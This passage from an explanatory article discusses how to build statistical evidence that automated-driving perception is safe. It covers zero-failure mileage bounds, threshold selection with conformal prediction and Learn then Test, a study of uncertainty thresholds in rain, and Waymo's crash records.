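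Their pedestrian example shows how a test can miss a weakness. They searched a trained network for features that respond mainly to the lower body. On 383 street images from Munich, the ten features they list were active in 80% to 85% of cases when the lower body was visible, but in only 5% to 25% after they covered it. Counting missed pedestrians would not have revealed what the network relied on. If few people in the test set stand behind parked cars, a good score may therefore be weak evidence that the network detects those who do.

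### 275 million miles without a death

For events that occur at random along the road, the bound becomes a distance. If *A* is the highest acceptable number of events per mile, a test without any event must cover

distance = −ln δ / A

A widely cited benchmark for human drivers in the United States is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a car has a lower death rate takes 2.996 / (1.09 · 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

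The distance depends heavily on the confidence level. It would be 102 million miles at 67% confidence and 422 million at 99%. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 uses 67% in an example but does not require any particular level.

A good car can also fail this test. One that is twice as safe as the benchmark would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. Testers can decide in advance to allow one death, but they then need 435 million miles. They cannot start with the shorter test and extend it only if someone dies, because a car exactly at the limit would then have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

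The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same throughout the test.

### Proposals for testing less

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce this distance. One of the more promising is to count a frequent precursor instead of the rare event. An emergency brake activates needlessly only after its software predicts a collision that is not going to happen, and most such predictions do not lead to braking. If the limit is one needless activation in a million kilometres, and at most one false prediction in 100 triggers the brakes, developers have to show that false predictions occur less than once in 10,000 kilometres. That takes about 30,000 kilometres of driving without a false prediction, instead of three million without a needless activation.

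The figure of one in 100 also needs evidence. Because the two error probabilities add up, 95% confidence overall could require 97.5% confidence in each part. Recordings from an earlier model can supply this evidence if the new software makes similar false predictions on them, but Betschinske and colleagues found no established way to correct for differences.

Extreme value analysis estimates the risk of collisions from near misses. Analysts fit a probability distribution to the closest encounters in ordinary driving and extrapolate to collisions. In earlier studies, the estimates were consistent with traffic statistics after much less driving, although they depended heavily on how the researchers measured a near miss.

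The other proposals have limits too:

- Sequential testing lets engineers evaluate the results continuously and continue after a failure under rules fixed in advance. With 99% confidence, it shortens a flawless test only if they accept a probability above 90% of rejecting a car that is good enough.
- Bayesian statistics can include knowledge from earlier models. There is no standard way to turn that knowledge into numbers, and small software changes can make it misleading.
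- Difficult routes produce more failures per kilometre, and engineers could weight the results to match ordinary driving. Betschinske and colleagues found no published study that had done this for road tests.
- Replaying old recordings can test new software, but new sensors or a different mounting position change what the car would have recorded.
- Tests of selected scenarios are efficient, but there is no agreed threshold for how many scenarios are enough, and no direct conversion into kilometres.

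They conclude that none of the ten can fully replace road testing. Several could still reduce it, and counting precursors also shows engineers where the system comes close to failing.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Statistical methods can also help developers choose a setting, such as the size of a safety margin or the uncertainty above which the software rejects a detection. One such method, conformal prediction, uses a calibration set of labelled examples held out from training. Suppose a developer wants boxes that contain the whole pedestrian. For each of 99 detected pedestrians in the calibration set, the developer measures how many pixels the predicted box must grow on every side to enclose the true box. If the 95th smallest of these numbers is 12, the software enlarges every future box by 12 pixels on every side.

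The next pedestrian also has such a number, and it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the enlarged box contains the person. This reasoning works for any network, though a poor one will need a large margin. It does not cover pedestrians for whom the network draws no box.

Learn then Test chooses a threshold that keeps an error rate below a limit with a stated probability. In a simple version, the developer lists candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient and tests each on the same 100 independent examples. Suppose at most 10% of examples may contain an error, and the allowed probability of choosing a threshold that exceeds this limit, δ, is 5%. The strictest candidate produces no errors, the next four and the third six. If the true error rate were 10%, four or fewer errors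 would occur with a probability of 2.4%, which is below δ, so the second candidate passes. Six or fewer would occur with a probability of 11.7%, so the third fails, and the developer stops there and uses the second. This procedure can select a threshold that exceeds the limit only if the first such candidate on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Both methods assume that the car will meet the same mix of inputs as in calibration. If developers know how the mix changes, they can give more weight to calibration examples that are more common in use than in calibration. But this requires the ratio of the two probability densities, which is hard to estimate for street scenes.

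### Moving a threshold into rain

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested what happens to car detection in lidar data from KITTI and nuScenes when conditions change. For each data set, they trained four networks of the same design from different random starting points. A car counted as detected only if at least three of the four networks found it.

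Patel and Jung measured the uncertainty of a detection by how little the networks' boxes overlapped and by how low the networks' average confidence was. The software rejected detections whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. They aimed to keep wrong detections to at most 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of the accepted ones, averaged over frames. They also tried limits of 5% and 10% to explore how the method behaves.

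They used Learn then Test to choose a threshold under one condition and applied it unchanged under another. They moved thresholds from near to far cars, from clear weather to rain, and from one data set and its detector to the other, as well as in the reverse directions. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections in the new condition. They called the target "applicable" there if the whole interval was within the limit, "not applicable" if the whole interval was above it, and "not determined" otherwise. Repeating this with five random divisions of the data gave 240 outcomes.

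When Patel and Jung counted every frame as an independent trial, 168 of the 240 outcomes were either "applicable" or "not applicable". At the 1% limit, a threshold on box overlap chosen on nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five divisions. Some thresholds also failed after a change of distance, but in at most three divisions. In rain, thresholds failed only at the looser limits. At 10%, at least one of the two uncertainty measures failed in at least four divisions after a move into rain, and also after moves to far cars.

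But frames from one recording are not independent. A nuScenes recording lasts about 20 seconds, and its labelled frames are half a second apart, so they show many of the same cars. When Patel and Jung counted each recording as a single trial, only five of the 240 outcomes were determined, all of them "applicable" at the 10% limit on nuScenes.

So little remained because, for a limit of 1%, the zero-failure bound requires at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The test needs more because it uses a two-sided confidence interval, which splits the permitted error probability between its two ends. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight, and KITTI's has 45. Even when frames were counted instead of recordings, there were too few to choose any threshold for a limit of 0.1%.

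### Why AUROC did not reveal the problem

A developer might hope to notice such failures from AUROC, which measures how well an uncertainty score separates correct from wrong detections. These are the changes Patel and Jung found for four moves that led to failures when they counted by frame:

| Move | Uncertainty measure | AUROC | Wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Box overlap | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
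| Near to far, nuScenes | Box overlap | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Confidence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Box overlap | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, AUROC rose slightly, but the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17% with a threshold chosen for the 10% limit. AUROC depends only on how the score ranks correct and wrong detections, not on how many of each there are. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones. With 100 correct and 50 wrong detections, it accepts 80 and 5, so 5.9% of the accepted ones are wrong. If the number of wrong detections doubles to 100, it accepts 10 of them and the share rises to 11.1%, although AUROC stays the same.

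The wrong detections in rain were also distributed differently across frames. This matters because the target averages the share of accepted detections that are wrong in each frame. A wrong detection counts as 100% if it is the only accepted detection in its frame, but as 10% if it is one of ten.

The networks' boxes generally overlapped more on KITTI than on nuScenes, so a threshold set on nuScenes was too lenient on KITTI. It accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes, even though the score separated correct from wrong detections better on KITTI.

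### Meeting the target by discarding cars

At the 1% limit, thresholds that still met the target in a new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Choosing a new threshold there hardly helped, as the median share kept was at most 33%. These losses came on top of cars the networks had already missed. On nuScenes, where Patel and Jung trained the networks for only about half the usual time, the detections covered 40% of the labelled cars before any rejection.

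A frame without accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so software that rejected every detection would meet the target. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target on missed objects. For a pedestrian detector, the second target would matter more.

The study covers only cars and one network design. The rainy recordings come from different places and traffic than the dry ones, so rain may not have caused the change. But the counting problem would affect any test that treats neighbouring frames as separate evidence. If a target does not hold in rain, Patel and Jung suggest choosing a separate threshold for rain, using one threshold that passes in every condition, adding other safety measures or restricting the ODD. A separate threshold requires the car to detect rain, and developers must include rain-detection errors in the calculation.

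### Weighting conditions by exposure

Once developers have an error rate for each condition, they can combine them. If πc is the share of driving in condition *c* and Ac the error rate there, the overall rate is

A = Σ πc · Ac

According to Patel and Jung, a safety-case method by Salay, Czarnecki and others splits perception errors by condition in this way, and a 2026 method called CUBICS weights its estimates by how often each situation occurs.

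The invented pedestrian detector from the discussion of iteration missed 1% of pedestrians by day, 3% under street lamps and 12% between lamps. These conditions made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the test set, so the overall miss rate was 0.8 × 1% + 0.15 × 3% + 0.05 × 12% = 1.85%. If winter raises the share between lamps to 20% and lowers the daytime share to 65%, the same detector misses 3.5%. Developers can therefore record dark streets far more often than cars drive on them and reweight the average using the real shares, as long as they know them.

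Requiring every condition to meet the limit avoids relying on each condition's share of driving, because an average cannot exceed the highest value in it. This works only if the recordings within each condition resemble real driving. A condition such as "night, between street lamps" can still hide a difference between people in light and dark coats.

The sum leaves out unknown conditions. If they make up a share *u* of driving, developers can cautiously assume that the detector misses everyone in them. With *u* at 1%, the upper limit for the example rises from 1.85% to 2.8%. To estimate *u*, developers could examine 10,000 independently chosen scenes. If all of them fit a known condition, *u* is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence.

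However, someone has to recognise that a scene does not fit the existing categories. An annotator who files the first electric scooter under "pedestrian, day" makes the estimate of *u* too low. The estimate also applies only to the places and period of the recordings. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even unlimited data may never cover everything if developers collect them badly.

### Crash records of a robotaxi fleet

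Large fleets now make it possible to measure harm directly. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
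| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The human figures come from police reports and traffic volumes for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for where in each city its cars drive, since some districts have more crashes than others. Its own crash counts come from the reports it must file with NHTSA, which include much smaller incidents than police records do. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human figure because it assumes that drivers do not report 32% of them to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%.

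Chance does not explain the pedestrian result either. Seven crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about 14 at 95% confidence, which is still 84% below the benchmark. The smaller improvement in rear-end crashes may partly reflect other drivers hitting Waymo's cars. The table does not show how many of those crashes followed needless braking.

Waymo has an interest in these figures, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, is consistent with them. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) identifies Austin as an exception. *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) is more sceptical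 because crash data for automated vehicles are harder to sort through than those for human drivers.

### Judging perception by its results

Counting injured pedestrians does not require a formal definition of a pedestrian. Crash records reflect the performance of the whole car, including combinations of errors that component tests miss, and a missed detection does not count against the car if another sensor made up for it. The records are good evidence that Waymo's service, as it operated during the recorded miles, injured fewer people than human drivers would have. A regulator can use such records to judge whether a service reduces harm on average without knowing how the perception function works.

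The evidence is much weaker for deaths. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles of the zero-failure test, but that test requires no deaths, and Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. The benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also covers all American roads, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets. Waymo's software also changed many times over those miles.

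Averages can also hide a group for whom the car is more dangerous. Suppose wheelchair users account for 1% of the 93 pedestrian injury crashes in the benchmark. Human drivers would then be expected to injure about one wheelchair user over the whole distance, with a 39% chance of injuring none. So even if the cars injured none, that would be only weak evidence that they detect wheelchair users reliably. Developers would have to test with wheelchair users directly to find out.

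A company can collect crash records on this scale only after it has put cars on the road, so it needs other evidence for the first release and for each major change. The records also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash. When Waymo recalled its cars for passing stopped school buses, it knew of no resulting collisions, so the fault would not have appeared in its crash statistics.
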